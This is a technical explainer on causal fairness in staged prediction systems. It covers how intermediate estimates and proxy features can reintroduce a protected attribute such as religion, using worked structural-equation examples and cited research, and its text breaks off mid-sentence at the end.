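# Sequentially generated predictions and fairness: how intermediate features can bring back a protected attribute

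## Causal diagrams, protected attributes and what counts as unfair influence

Many prediction systems work in stages. They use recorded data about a person to construct intermediate values, such as an estimated income or a risk category, and then predict an outcome from those values. Algorithmic fairness is the study of how such predictions depend on a protected attribute, which is a characteristic such as race, sex, religion or age that should influence the prediction only in permitted ways, if at all. Systems that work in stages pose a particular problem because an attribute that a designer removes at one stage can come back at another.

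Suppose an employer wants to predict how well applicants will do a job. Work experience is a good guide to performance, but application forms describe it badly, so the employer uses two formulas. One estimates each applicant's experience from exam results and home neighbourhood, and the other predicts performance from that estimate. Neither formula uses religion. An auditor who inspects the performance formula sees only estimated experience as an input, which looks entirely job-related. But people of different religions often live in different neighbourhoods, so an applicant's religion shifts the estimate, which shifts the prediction. If neighbourhood has no bearing on anyone's real experience, this route from religion to the prediction exists only because of how the employer chose to estimate experience.

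Saying exactly what went wrong takes a notation for what depends on what, and a decision about which dependences are objectionable.

### Structural causal models

A structural causal model is a set of variables, each with a structural equation. The equation determines the variable's value from its direct causes, called its parents, and a random error that represents everything the model leaves out. A causal diagram shows the same structure with an arrow from each parent to each variable it directly affects.

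The field's standard example is graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, in 1973. Loftus, Russell and colleagues (2018) report in *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* that the university admitted about 44.3% of the men who applied and 34.6% of the women, yet each department admitted men and women at roughly the same rate. A larger share of the women than of the men had applied to the most selective departments. Plečko and Bareinboim (2022) model the case in *Causal Fairness Analysis* with three variables: sex A (0 for female, 1 for male), department D (0 for arts and humanities, 1 for sciences) and decision Y (1 for admission).

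- A is 0 or 1 with equal probability.
- D is 1 with probability 0.5 + 0.2A.
- Y is 1 with probability 0.1 + 0.7D.

Here A is a parent of D, and D is a parent of Y. A variable's ancestors are its parents, their parents, and so on, so A is an ancestor of Y, and D and Y are descendants of A. The diagram has no arrow directly from A to Y. This is its strong assumption, because it rules out a direct effect of sex on the decision, whereas an arrow would only allow one.

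An intervention deletes a variable's equation, puts a constant in its place and leaves the other equations alone. With A set to 1, an applicant chooses a science department with probability 0.7 and gains admission with probability 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.59. With A set to 0, the probability of admission is 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.45. The effect of A on Y is the difference, 14 percentage points. (Plečko and Bareinboim chose the coefficients to match the gap in their data. It is wider than the campus-wide gap, probably because the commonly used public version of the data covers only six large departments.)

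The hiring example needs more variables. In the linear version below, religion is a continuous score, say from unobservant to devout, to keep the arithmetic simple. U and the errors e1 to e5 are independent standard normal variables.

| Variable | Meaning | Structural equation |
|---|---|---|
| U | family background | no parents |
| A | religion (protected) | A = U + e1 |
| Z | exam results | Z = U + e2 |
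| V | neighbourhood | V = A + e3 |
| W | work experience | W = A + Z + e4 |
| Y | job performance | Y = W + e5 |

These equations form the world model, which describes how the recorded variables and the real outcome arise. The employer's two formulas belong to a separate pipeline model, in which an estimate Ŵ replaces W.

### Direct, indirect and spurious influence

Direct influence runs along an arrow from the attribute to the outcome, as when an admissions officer marks down applications because they come from women. Indirect influence passes through something else the attribute affects. For example, an applicant's sex may affect which department they apply to, and the department affects their chance of admission.

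Spurious influence is a link between the attribute and the outcome that the attribute does not cause. It arises when the two share a cause, or when the attribute is correlated with another cause of the outcome. Plečko and Bareinboim give the example of COMPAS, software that courts in Broward County, Florida, have used to predict reoffending. It was 9 percentage points more likely to classify non-white people as high-risk than white people. Race and age may be correlated among the people it scored, and age may affect the score. If so, part of the gap is due to age rather than race.

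In the hiring model, an intervention that raises A by one unit raises W and Y by one unit each, so the effect of A on Y is 1. But the association between them, measured as the slope of Y on A in the data, is 1.5. The extra half comes from family background, U. Applicants whose A is one unit higher have a U that is half a unit higher on average, which raises their exam results, experience and performance by half a unit each.

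A raw gap between groups does not show which causal path produced it. Plečko and Bareinboim compare their Berkeley model with a second model in which department does not affect admission and the university favours men directly, so that Y is 1 with probability 0.1 + 0.14A. Both models produce a 14-point gap, but direct discrimination accounts for all of it in the second model and none of it in the Berkeley model.

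Researchers disagree about whether spurious influence is unfair. Loftus and colleagues would not call a prediction unfair merely because it shares a cause with A, since A does not then cause the prediction. Other researchers they discuss call the same pattern spurious discrimination. Loftus and colleagues reply that anyone who objects to this pattern should treat the common cause as another protected attribute. In the hiring model, that would mean protecting family background as well as religion.

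### Statistical parity, unawareness and counterfactual fairness

Write Ŷ for the prediction. Statistical parity, also known as demographic parity, holds when predictions have the same distribution in every group:

P(Ŷ = y | A = a) = P(Ŷ = y | A = a′) for all y, a and a′.

Statistical parity can be checked from data without a causal model, but it treats all routes from a protected attribute to a prediction alike. In *Tuning Derivatives for Causal Fairness in Machine Learning*, Edström, Barros and colleagues (2026) give the example of a reoffending score that uses a person's number of prior offences. If age and race are related to prior offences, the score cannot meet statistical parity without dropping prior offences, however relevant they are.

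Fairness through unawareness requires only that the system leave A out of its inputs. The hiring system passes this test, so the test is unreliable. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) shows that leaving A out can even create unfairness where none existed. In its example, an insurer predicts accidents Y from whether a driver owns a red car, X. Aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. Members of one racial group also prefer red cars but are no more aggressive than anyone else. In the simplest linear version, X = A + U and Y = U, where U is now aggressiveness and A and U are independent with variance 1. A regression of Y on X alone gives the prediction X/2, so raising A by one unit raises the predicted accident rate by half a unit, although A has no effect on accidents. A regression on both X and A gives X − A, which equals U exactly, so here the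 insurer has to use race to cancel its effect on the prediction.

The cancellation depends on the diagram. If red cars themselves caused accidents, predictions from a regression on X and A would again vary with A.

Kusner and colleagues' own criterion, counterfactual fairness, concerns a single person: the prediction should be the same in the actual world and in a world where that person's protected attribute had been different. Let X now stand for all the recorded features other than A, and E for all the background terms (in the hiring model, U and the errors). Ŷ is counterfactually fair if

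P(Ŷ_{A←a}(E) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(E) = y | X = x, A = a)

for every y and every value a′ that A can take. The subscript A←a′ means that an intervention has set A to a′. Both sides condition on the same record, x and a, because both concern the same person.

The calculation has three steps. Abduction infers the background terms from the person's record, action replaces the equation for A, and prediction recomputes the variables downstream of A. Suppose an applicant has A = 1, Z = 2 and W = 4. The equation for W implies that e4 = 4 − 1 − 2 = 1. If A is changed to 0 while e4 and Z stay the same, W becomes 0 + 2 + 1 = 3. A system that predicted performance directly from W would lower its prediction from 4 to 3 for the same person with a different religion, so it would not be counterfactually fair.

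Kusner and colleagues also prove a lemma that gives the simplest way to meet the criterion: *a predictor is counterfactually fair if it is a function of the non-descendants of A.* An intervention on A can change only A and the variables downstream of it. No chain of arrows leads from A to a non-descendant, so non-descendants keep their values, and so does any function of them.

In the hiring model, exam results Z are a non-descendant of A, while V and W are descendants. The best prediction of Y from Z alone is 1.5Z. A has no effect on this prediction, but the prediction explains only 56% of the variance in performance, compared with 88% for a prediction from W. Using only non-descendants typically loses accuracy in this way. *Counterfactually Fair Conformal Prediction* (2025) points out that if every feature descends from A, nothing remains to predict from. The usual solution is to infer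 hidden traits that A does not affect and predict from those.

The lemma's condition is sufficient but not necessary. The predictor can use a descendant of A if the dependence on A cancels, as in X − A above, though Kusner and colleagues warn that this will not happen in general. In a system with stages, the condition must also hold for the inputs to every earlier stage. The employer's performance formula has one input, Ŵ, but Ŵ depends on V, which depends on A.

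Researchers have disagreed about how far counterfactual fairness differs from statistical parity. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argued that any counterfactually fair algorithm also satisfies statistical parity, and that a trivial modification makes any algorithm that satisfies statistical parity counterfactually fair. The prediction 1.5Z is a counterexample to the first claim. It is counterfactually fair, but its association with A is 0.75 because family background affects both exam results and religion. Without such common causes, counterfactual fairness can imply statistical parity, and *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) proves that it does in the Berkeley example.

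The other half, that statistical parity implies counterfactual fairness, fails even without common causes. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (Silva, 2024) considers a score whose mean and spread differ between two groups, and a predictor that standardises the score within each group. Predictions then have the same distribution in both groups, so statistical parity holds. Counterfactual fairness requires that each person would also have had the same standing in the other group. This is true only if the score people have is perfectly correlated with the score they would have had in the other group, and nobody can observe both. Silva, who also co-wrote the 2017 paper, makes a convincing argument, but it exposes the weak point of his own criterion, because two causal models can fit all the data equally well, even experimental data, and still give different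 answers about whether a predictor is counterfactually fair.

### Permitted and forbidden paths

Basic counterfactual fairness treats every effect of A as objectionable. Chiappa (2019), in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, argues that this is too strict for cases like Berkeley. She regards the path from sex through department to admission as fair, as far as the college is concerned, and the direct path from sex to admission as unfair. Her criterion therefore changes A along the unfair paths only. An admission decision is fair to a female applicant if the college would have made the same decision had it treated her as male, with her choice of department unchanged.

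A permitted path is a causal route from A to the outcome that someone has judged acceptable for the prediction to use, and a forbidden path is one judged unacceptable. Other authors label variables instead. In *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017) call a variable "resolving" if A influences it in a way they accept as non-discriminatory. A prediction shows unresolved discrimination if a directed path runs from A to the prediction without passing through a resolving variable. Plečko and Bareinboim take their corresponding term, "business necessity", from American discrimination law. Under disparate impact doctrine, a practice that is neutral on its face can be unlawful if it harms a protected group, but the law may allow an employer to use variables that matter to the business even when they correlate with the protected attribute.

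The fairness requirement depends largely on which causal paths are permitted. *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity* (2023) finds that if no path is permitted as a business necessity, the requirement is close to statistical parity. If only the direct effect is forbidden, it is close to predictive parity, under which people with the same prediction have the same average outcome regardless of group.

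This choice does not follow from any theorem. Loftus and colleagues describe the acceptance of department choice at Berkeley as "a judgement call", and they note doubts in the original Berkeley study itself, which described women as "shunted by their socialisation and education" towards crowded and poorly funded fields. In the hiring model, an employer and a critic can likewise accept the same equations and disagree about whether the path A → W → Y is legitimate. The employer can say that it is, because the job needs experience. The critic can reply that the arrow from religion to experience may exist because earlier employers turned people away.

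Which influences count as unfair also depends on the starting presumption. Kilbertus and colleagues contrast a sceptical view, which forbids every path from A unless a resolving variable justifies it, with a benevolent view, which allows every path unless it runs through a designated proxy, such as a name, that should not affect the prediction. Choosing which attributes to protect also takes judgement. Kusner and colleagues allow a predictor to use the causes of A, but add that if this looks wrong, the list of protected attributes is probably too short. A list that includes race, for example, should normally include the mother's race too. Silva insists that this was advice, not part of the definition, which takes the list as given.

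Data also cannot replace the diagram, even after someone has named the resolving variables. Kilbertus and colleagues prove that no criterion computed from the joint distribution of attribute, features, outcome and prediction can determine in general whether the most accurate predictor shows unresolved discrimination. Their proof uses two diagrams that can generate identical data, although only one has an unresolved path from A to the prediction. The data are identical only if the coefficients happen to take particular values, and many causal analyses assume that this does not happen. Kilbertus and colleagues reply that it is not unusual in designed predictors, because designers deliberately tune one path to cancel another.

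## How a generated variable gets different parents and a different equation

An applicant's real work experience comes from the jobs that earlier employers gave them, but the hiring employer estimates it with a formula that can use anything on the application form. Edström and colleagues analyse such mismatches with two structural causal models, one for the world and one for the prediction algorithm. Every variable in the world model has a counterpart in the algorithm's model.

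### Two models with matching variables

A variable's counterpart in the system may be the recorded variable itself. For example, the exam results on an application form are the applicant's real exam results, so they keep their real parents and equation. Otherwise, the counterpart is a generated variable, which the system constructs to replace the real one and which is marked with a hat, as in Ŵ. A generated variable has a different equation from the variable it replaces and may have different parents. The outcome Y always has a generated counterpart, Ŷ.

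Research on causal fairness has mostly dealt with systems in which the outcome is the only generated variable. *Causal Bias Detection in Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Plečko, 2026) gives each equation a switch that selects either the real version or the model's version, and works out how much each switch changes the gap between groups. If a system replaces only the outcome's equation, only that replacement can change the gap. Generating an intermediate variable as well adds a second replacement that can widen or narrow it. A language model can supply its own equation for every attribute in a profile, as *Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models* (Okanović, Hoefler and Plečko, 2026) notes.

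In Plečko's equations, both versions of a variable have the same parents, but Edström and colleagues let the parents differ. This suits pipelines better because designers choose inputs from whatever data they have.

In the paper's example, a reoffending score uses a person's number of prior offences. Age is a parent of the recorded number, since older people have had more years in which to offend. If age must not influence the score, even through prior offences, the designer can generate a substitute, P̂, with an equation that leaves age out, so that age is not a parent of P̂. The designer then predicts reoffending from P̂ instead of the recorded number.

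P̂ still has to depend on other variables. In the simplified diagram that Edström and colleagues use, the only other parent of prior offences is race, which is also protected, so a real system would need further records from which to estimate it. They acknowledge in an appendix that this approach needs some other variable on which to regress the one it replaces.

Many systems contain generated variables even though nobody designed them with a causal model in mind. Three kinds are especially common:

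- Imputed values fill gaps in a record with estimates based on the rest of it.
- Stacked model scores are predictions from one layer of models that become inputs to another. *Towards Understanding Fairness and its Composition in Ensemble Machine Learning* (2022) describes a system with two such layers before the final classifier.
- Embeddings are lists of numbers that a neural network computes from an image or a text, and a second model can use them as features. *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (2026) examines small prediction models that use embeddings of chest X-rays in this way.

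How a variable is generated can affect fairness in practice. *The influence of missing data mechanisms and simple missing data handling techniques* (2025) describes a study by Fernando and colleagues (2021) of six datasets with missing values. Overall, imputing the missing values gave more accurate but less fair predictions than deleting the incomplete rows.

### What can change in the equation

A generated variable can keep the same parents and still behave very differently. In *Why Fair Labels Can Yield Unfair Predictions*, Ashurst, Carey and colleagues (2022) imagine a hiring test that applicants with a maths degree pass 51% of the time and applicants with a statistics degree pass 49% of the time. Of the men, 80% studied maths and 20% statistics, and the shares are reversed for the women. The men's pass rate is therefore 1.2 percentage points higher than the women's.

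A model now predicts the test result from the applicant's degree, which is also the only parent of the real result. If the model outputs a probability and is trained to minimise squared error, it predicts 0.51 for mathematicians and 0.49 for statisticians, and the gap between men and women stays at 1.2 points. If it has to output "pass" or "fail" and is trained to maximise the number of correct predictions, it predicts a pass for every mathematician and a fail for every statistician. It then predicts a pass for 80% of the men and 20% of the women, so the gap grows to 60 points because the function has changed, even though the parent is the same.

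A generated variable can also lose a parent, as P̂ loses age. In the hiring model, real experience is W = A + Z + e4. The employer could replace it with Ŵ = Z, so that religion is no longer a parent.

Gaining a parent is less familiar, because the textbook intervention sets a variable to a constant and so only removes arrows. *A Calculus for Stochastic Interventions* (Correa and Bareinboim, 2020) studies interventions that replace a variable's function with a new one. In one example, students decide whether to attend after-hours tutoring based on their motivation. The school then assigns tutoring to students with low previous grades instead, so tutoring loses motivation as a parent and gains previous grades. *Credible Bounds for Causal Quantities with Continuous Outcomes* (2026) gives the rule for redrawing the diagram, which is to delete the arrows from the old parents and add arrows from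 the new ones. The employer's original formula also adds a parent. It estimates experience from exam results and neighbourhood, so neighbourhood is a parent of the estimate even though it has no effect on real experience.

The last possible change is to drop the random error. Most prediction formulas return an average for people with the same inputs, and real people vary around that average. van Buuren (2026), in *Predicting missing values. A good idea?*, measured the consequences in simulated data with half of the outcome values missing. When the predictors were weak, filling the gaps with averages had these effects:

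- The correlation between the outcome and its main predictor rose from 0.48 to 0.60.
- The standard deviation of the outcome fell from 1.04 to 0.82.
- The share of cases above the true 90th percentile fell from 10% to about 5%, which matters if a later stage applies a cut-off.
- The slope of the outcome on the predictor stayed at 0.40.

The same is true of the hiring model. If the employer uses Ŵ = A + Z, without e4, the effect of religion on the estimate is still 1 and the association is still 1.5. But estimated experience predicts a person's religion better than real experience does, because religion accounts for 75% of the variance in estimated experience and 64% of the variance in real experience.

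In van Buuren's simulation, adding random noise to the imputed values restored the correlation and the spread but doubled the mean squared error. The noise has the right distribution, but it is unrelated to how far each individual differs from the average. The applicant with A = 1, Z = 2 and W = 4 has one unit more experience than the average of 3 for applicants with the same religion and exam results. Adding a random number to 3 does not recover this applicant's extra unit.

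### Joining the two diagrams

An auditor who has the employer's code can trace a prediction back to estimated experience, and from there to exam results and neighbourhood. The auditor can't trace it any further, because the code takes both of these from the application form and doesn't mention religion.

| Variable | Parents in the world | Parents in the employer's code |
|---|---|---|
| Religion | family background | not in the code |
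| Exam results | family background | none |
| Neighbourhood | religion | none |
| Work experience | religion, exam results | exam results, neighbourhood |
| Job performance | work experience | estimated experience |

To find out whether religion is an ancestor of the prediction, the auditor has to join the two diagrams, using the world diagram for the parents of recorded variables and the code diagram for the parents of generated ones. The joined diagram contains the route from religion through neighbourhood and estimated experience to the prediction. Neither diagram contains this route on its own, because the world diagram has no arrow from neighbourhood to experience and the code diagram has no arrow from religion. Ashurst and colleagues likewise draw gender, degree, the real test result and the prediction in one graph, although their predictor has no access to gender.

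Some questions should be answered from the code alone. In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) ask which inputs an algorithm's output depends on. They separate a person's true features from the values entered into the algorithm, and treat only the entered values as causes of the output. In one example, a function returns the first of its two inputs, and the two inputs are always equal in the data. They argue that the second input should get a relevance of zero, since changing it alone would not change the output.

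That answer is correct about relevance to the function, but it does not settle whether an attribute influences a prediction. Suppose the second input is a protected attribute, and the first is a feature that the attribute completely determines in the world. Intervening on the attribute would change the prediction, even though the attribute's relevance to the function is still zero.

The joined diagram should also keep the real variable alongside its generated version. Suppose the employer estimated experience from an applicant's current salary, which depends on real experience. If the estimate replaced real experience in the diagram, salary and experience would affect each other. Work on replacing equations usually excludes such loops. Correa and Bareinboim assume there are none, and *Scope-Restricted Backtracking Counterfactuals* (2026) allows only a variable's non-descendants to become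 its new parents.

A pipeline does not need this restriction, because the estimate is an additional variable and salary still depends on the real one. The joined diagram then contains the route A → W → salary → Ŵ → Ŷ, so religion affects the estimate through W, the variable the estimate was supposed to replace.

### Statistical parity in derivatives

The joined diagram shows which paths exist, and Edström and colleagues use derivatives to measure the influence along them. The derivative of an equation with respect to one of its inputs is the change in its output per unit change in that input, with the other inputs held fixed. By the chain rule, the influence along a path is the product of the derivatives at each step.

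Take a directed path V₁ → V₂ → … → Vₙ that starts at the protected attribute, V₁ = A, and ends at the prediction, Vₙ = Ŷ. Write f_k for the equation of V_k. The prediction satisfies statistical parity in derivatives along this path if

∂f₂/∂v₁ × ∂f₃/∂v₂ × … × ∂fₙ/∂vₙ₋₁ = 0

for every value of A and of the background terms. (Edström and colleagues pair this with a second criterion, predictive parity in derivatives, for the paths that a prediction is permitted to use.) The definition suits continuous attributes such as age. For attributes with separate categories, they recommend comparing outputs at two values of the attribute instead.

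The words "for every value" are important. If the employer used Ŵ = Z + A², the A² term would add nothing to the slope of a straight line fitted to Ŵ and A, because its rise on one side of zero would offset its fall on the other. But the derivative with respect to A is 2A, which is zero only at A = 0. Similarly, *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* removed all linear information about demographic groups from X-ray embeddings, but nonlinear models could still recover some demographic information.

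A product is zero if any of its factors is zero, so a designer can choose which factor to make zero. In the reoffending example, one option is to make the prediction insensitive to prior offences, which discards everything they reveal about a person. The other is to generate P̂ so that it does not respond to age, without limiting how strongly the prediction responds to P̂.

Breaking a link closes only the paths that run through it. The employer's original formula does not use religion, so the partial derivative of Ŵ with respect to A is zero and the path A → Ŵ → Ŷ is closed. But suppose the formula is Ŵ = Z + bV, where b is the weight on neighbourhood, and the prediction is Ŷ = Ŵ. Neighbourhood changes by one unit per unit of religion, so the product along A → V → Ŵ → Ŷ is 1 × b × 1 = b, and this path stays open unless b is zero.

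Experiments with stacked models fit this pattern. *An Empirical Study of Modular Bias Mitigators and Ensembles* (2022) tested systems in which the first layer of models was protected against bias but the final model was not. When the final model received the original data as well as the first layer's scores, results were extremely poor on disparate impact, which compares how often different groups get a favourable outcome. This statistical measure cannot show which causal path was responsible, but the original data gave the final model a route around the protected layer. The study recommends either withholding that data or protecting the final model too.

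The criterion applies to each path separately, so it is stricter than requiring that A have no overall effect. In the red-car example, the insurer's prediction is X − A. The product along A → X → Ŷ is 1 and the direct path from A to Ŷ contributes −1, so the influence of race cancels out and the prediction meets the looser requirement. But it fails statistical parity in derivatives on both paths because neither value is zero.

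Edström and colleagues add that if the criterion holds along a path, at least one arrow on that path must be missing. This is true in linear models but slightly too strong in general. Suppose religion affects estimated experience only for applicants with above-average exam results, and estimated experience affects the prediction only for those with below-average results. The product is then zero for everyone, although both arrows are present.

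They also prove that if the criterion holds along every directed path from A to Ŷ, then A has no direct or indirect effect on the prediction. The result does not cover spurious influence, and the hiring model shows why. Call the following pipeline version (a). It keeps the exam results' own contribution to experience and drops the rest, as in a construction that Edström and colleagues give in an appendix:

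Ŵ = Z, Ŷ = Ŵ.

The only parent of Ŵ is Z, and the only parent of Z is family background. No directed path leads from religion to the prediction, so the effect of A on Ŷ is 0, while its effect on real performance is 1. The applicant with A = 1 and Z = 2 gets a prediction of 2, and would get the same prediction if A were 0.

Religion and the prediction are associated because family background raises both A and Z. The covariance of A and Z is 1 and the variance of A is 2, so the slope is 1/2 = 0.5, compared with 1.5 for real performance.

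Version (a) accounts for 50% of the variance in performance, slightly less than the 56% for the prediction 1.5Z. The weight of 1 on exam results comes from the real equation for experience. An employer who regressed experience on exam results alone would get a weight of 1.5, because exam results would also act as a proxy for religion, which that regression omits.

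## How proxies bring the attribute back when it is left out

Designers usually train an intermediate model on past cases, choosing the weights that minimize its errors. If religion affects actual experience and the employer leaves religion out of the inputs, training shifts weight to inputs that are correlated with religion. Those inputs then act as proxies, which carry information about the protected attribute and substitute for it in the prediction.

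Economists call this omitted-variable bias. As *Eliminating Latent Discrimination* (2018) explains, the estimate for an included variable can pick up part of an omitted factor's effect if that factor affects the outcome and is correlated with the variable. This is an error when the aim is to learn how much exam results contribute to experience, but the distorted weights predict experience better than the true ones, so more data will not remove the distortion from a model built for prediction.

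### Regression without the attribute

Suppose the employer has records of past employees, including their real experience. The real equation is W = A + Z + e4. Because e4 is unrelated to anything on the application form, the best prediction of W from the form is Z plus the best guess at A.

If the employer uses only exam results, the best guess at A is Z times the covariance of A and Z (1) divided by the variance of Z (2), which is 0.5Z. This gives version (b):

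Ŵ = Z + 0.5Z = 1.5Z.

As in version (a), religion has no effect on the estimate. The association is 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75.

If the employer adds neighbourhood, the best guess at A has the form pZ + qV. Its error must be uncorrelated with both inputs, which gives two equations:

- for Z: 2p + q = 1
- for V: p + 3q = 2

The solution is p = 0.2 and q = 0.6, and the result is version (c):

Ŵ = Z + 0.2Z + 0.6V = 1.2Z + 0.6V.

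Raising A by one unit raises V by one unit and does not change Z, so the effect of religion is 0.6. The association is (1.2 × 1 + 0.6 × 2)/2 = 1.2. Neighbourhood is not a parent of real experience and gets a weight only because it predicts religion. If the employer adds religion to the inputs, the regression gives A + Z and the weight on neighbourhood falls to zero.

The table compares these versions with version (a), Ŵ = Z. In each case the prediction of performance is Ŷ = Ŵ.

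| Version | Formula | Effect of A | Association with A | Variance in performance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | Z | 0 | 0.5 | 50% |
| (b) | 1.5Z | 0 | 0.75 | 56% |
| (c) | 1.2Z + 0.6V | 0.6 | 1.2 | 68% |
| Religion supplied | A + Z | 1 | 1.5 | 75% |

A proxy gets more weight the better it tracks the attribute. If the random error in neighbourhood had a variance of 4 instead of 1, neighbourhood's weight would be 0.27. If neighbourhood had no random error, its weight would be 1, and the formula would give the same estimates as one that used religion directly.

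Several weak proxies together can have the same effect as one strong proxy. If the form held five records like neighbourhood, each equal to A plus its own independent error, the regression would spread its weight over all five, and the effect of religion on the estimate would be 0.88. With ten such records, it would be 0.94. Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, follows earlier work in distinguishing simple proxies, which are single features linked to the attribute, from complex proxies, which are sets of features linked to it together. Reviewing inputs one at a time can miss complex proxies.

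### How a final model undoes a clean intermediate variable

Suppose the employer has read about version (a) and supplies Ŵ = Z, which religion does not affect. It then trains a final model to predict performance from Ŵ and neighbourhood. Performance is real experience plus an unrelated error, so the best prediction of Y from these inputs is the same as the best prediction of W:

Ŷ = 1.2Ŵ + 0.6V.

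The effect of religion is 0.6, the same as in version (c). Cleaning the intermediate variable did not change the effect because the final model had the same information as before, and neighbourhood was just as useful for prediction.

If the final model receives only Ŵ, training gives Ŷ = 1.5Ŵ, which is version (b). The effect of religion stays at zero, but the association rises from 0.5 to 0.75. To keep version (a), the employer has to fix the final formula at Ŷ = Ŵ and not retrain it.

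Edström and colleagues observed the same compensation in a simulation with neural networks. In this report's notation, their variables are A = U + e1, Z = U + e2, W = A + e4 and

Y = −A + Z + W + e5.

In the experiment, only the direct path from A to Y was forbidden. A network was trained on A, Z and W, then tuned with a penalty on the derivative of its prediction with respect to A. This was repeated 500 times at each of six noise levels, with 1,000 cases for training and 1,000 for testing.

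Under the strongest penalty, the average derivative for A went from about −1 to 0, as intended. But the derivatives for W and Z also fell, from about 1 to about 0.5 each, although the penalty did not apply to them. Edström and colleagues conclude that the network had shifted part of A's influence to W and Z, the two inputs correlated with A.

The exact values follow from the same two equations as before, because W is now A plus an independent error, as neighbourhood was. The best guess at A is 0.2Z + 0.6W. Putting this guess in place of A gives

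Ŷ = −(0.2Z + 0.6W) + Z + W = 0.8Z + 0.4W.

The reported value of about 0.5 is close to the exact value for W (0.4) but not for Z (0.8). The description may be imprecise, or 20 rounds of tuning may have been too few to reach the optimum. At the exact values, W, the closer proxy, absorbs three times as much of the shift as Z.

The shift improves accuracy. The predictor Z + W, which keeps the true weights and drops A, has a mean squared error 2 units above the minimum, while the excess for 0.8Z + 0.4W is only 0.6. But the permitted path through W now carries an effect of 0.4 instead of 1. This reduction of 0.6 is part of the forbidden negative influence, which has moved onto a permitted path. An auditor who checked only the derivative with respect to A would find zero and pass the network.

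### Comparing weights with and without the attribute

Anyone who has data on the attribute can look for this substitution by fitting the model twice, once without A and once with it. In version (c), adding religion lowers the weight on neighbourhood from 0.6 to 0 and the weight on exam results from 1.2 to 1. Neighbourhood was therefore purely a proxy, and exam results were partly one. Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, traces this approach back at least to a report by the US Federal Trade Commission. (Other methods search inside a program for intermediate computations that stand in for the attribute.)

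Tschantz points out that the comparison can mislead when two features are equally good predictors. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are identical and both equal the outcome. Ridge regression, which penalises large weights, gives either feature a weight of 1 on its own but 0.5 each when both are included. Each feature then looks like a proxy for the other, and deciding which one really is the proxy requires knowledge of the subject.

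The usual significance test can also miss a change in weights. Huang and Hooker (2026), in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, applied it to premiums quoted by 34 car insurers in Illinois. The usual formula is meant for independent regressions, but these two use the same prices, so it overstates the uncertainty. No insurer showed a statistically significant change under that formula. With a corrected formula, all 34 did, and for 16 of them the change also exceeded the threshold. Huang and Hooker present this as an illustration rather than a definitive audit because their data describe zip codes, not individual customers.

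Their regressions predict prices, which are the algorithm's output, but a test for the kind of proxy in version (c) has to predict the real outcome. If an auditor regresses the employer's predictions on exam results and neighbourhood, the weights are 1.2 and 0.6 whether or not religion is included, because the employer's formula calculates the predictions exactly from those two inputs. Adding the protected attribute to a regression of prices can change the other weights only if the regression leaves out some of the algorithm's inputs or gets the shape of its formula wrong.

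### Introduced unfairness

In version (c), the outcome itself depends on religion, so some influence in the prediction is unsurprising. But a model can also create a gap between groups that the outcome does not have, or widen one that it does. Ashurst and colleagues call this introduced unfairness. Their main measure, introduced total variation (ITV), is the gap between two groups in the average prediction minus the gap in the average outcome:

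ITV = |E(Ŷ | A = a₁) − E(Ŷ | A = a₀)| − |E(Y | A = a₁) − E(Y | A = a₀)|.

In the hiring test described earlier, the gap between men and women is 0.012 in the real results and 0.6 in the pass-or-fail predictions, so the introduced variation is 0.588.

Ashurst and colleagues say that training rewards such a gap when every optimal predictor has a positive ITV. In their analysis, whether this happens depends on two properties of the causal diagram.

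- Two variables are *d-connected* if there is an open path between them. A path is normally open unless two arrows meet head to head somewhere along it. Holding a variable fixed closes paths that pass through it, but opens paths on which two arrows meet at that variable or at one of its ancestors.
- An input is *requisite* if it is still d-connected to the model's loss when the prediction and all the other inputs are held fixed. Roughly, it may still help the prediction.

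They prove that a diagram is compatible with a model in which every optimal predictor has a positive ITV if and only if some requisite input is d-connected to A.

One direction of the proof uses the fact that some optimal predictor depends only on the requisite inputs. If none of these inputs is d-connected to A, they have the same distribution in every group, and so does the prediction. The gap between groups in the prediction is then zero, so it cannot exceed the gap in the outcome.

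For the other direction, Ashurst and colleagues construct a suitable model for every diagram that meets the condition. In one construction, the outcome is +1 for 60% of each group and −1 for the rest, so the outcome has no gap. The inputs reveal the outcome exactly for one group but contain no information about it for the other, so the best prediction for that second group is +1 for everyone. The average prediction is then 1 in the second group and 0.2 in the first, an introduced gap of 0.8. The unfairness comes entirely from the difference in how informative the inputs are.

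The condition is easy to meet but does not guarantee a gap. Ashurst and colleagues generated 1,000 random six-variable models that met the condition, and 20% had an ITV above 0.01 when the model had to output a single category.

A total can also hide a new influence. In another of their examples, reviewers give a score of 5 to both maths and statistics degrees, but add a point for men and subtract one for women. Men make up 80% of mathematicians and 20% of statisticians. A model that uses only the degree and minimises squared error predicts 5.6 for mathematicians and 4.4 for statisticians. The gap between men and women shrinks from 2 to 0.72, so ITV is negative. But the model now scores statisticians 1.2 points lower than mathematicians because most statisticians are women, even though reviewers value the two degrees equally.

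To detect this, Ashurst and colleagues define a path-specific introduced effect, which compares A's effect on the prediction with its effect on the outcome along chosen paths only. Through degree, A's effect is 0.72 on the prediction and 0 on the reviewers' scores. They warn that someone who considers degree a fair criterion could approve the path without noticing the difference.

Version (c) has the same structure. Its association with religion is 1.2, less than the 1.5 for real performance, so comparing the totals does not show that the prediction introduced any association. *Shortcomings of Counterfactual Fairness and a Proposed Modification* (2020) proposes a causal comparison, under which a prediction is unfair if the attribute affects it more strongly than it affects the real outcome. Version (c) also passes this test on total effects, because religion's effect is 0.6 on the prediction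 and 1 on real performance. The problem shows up only in the path-specific comparison, where religion's effect through neighbourhood is 0.6 on the prediction and 0 on real performance.

### Supplying the attribute

Under some loss functions, the best prediction is the average outcome for people with the same inputs. Squared error and cross-entropy, the usual loss for predicted probabilities, both have this property. Ashurst and colleagues prove that for these losses, giving the model A as an input removes any reward for introduced variation. The average prediction in group a is

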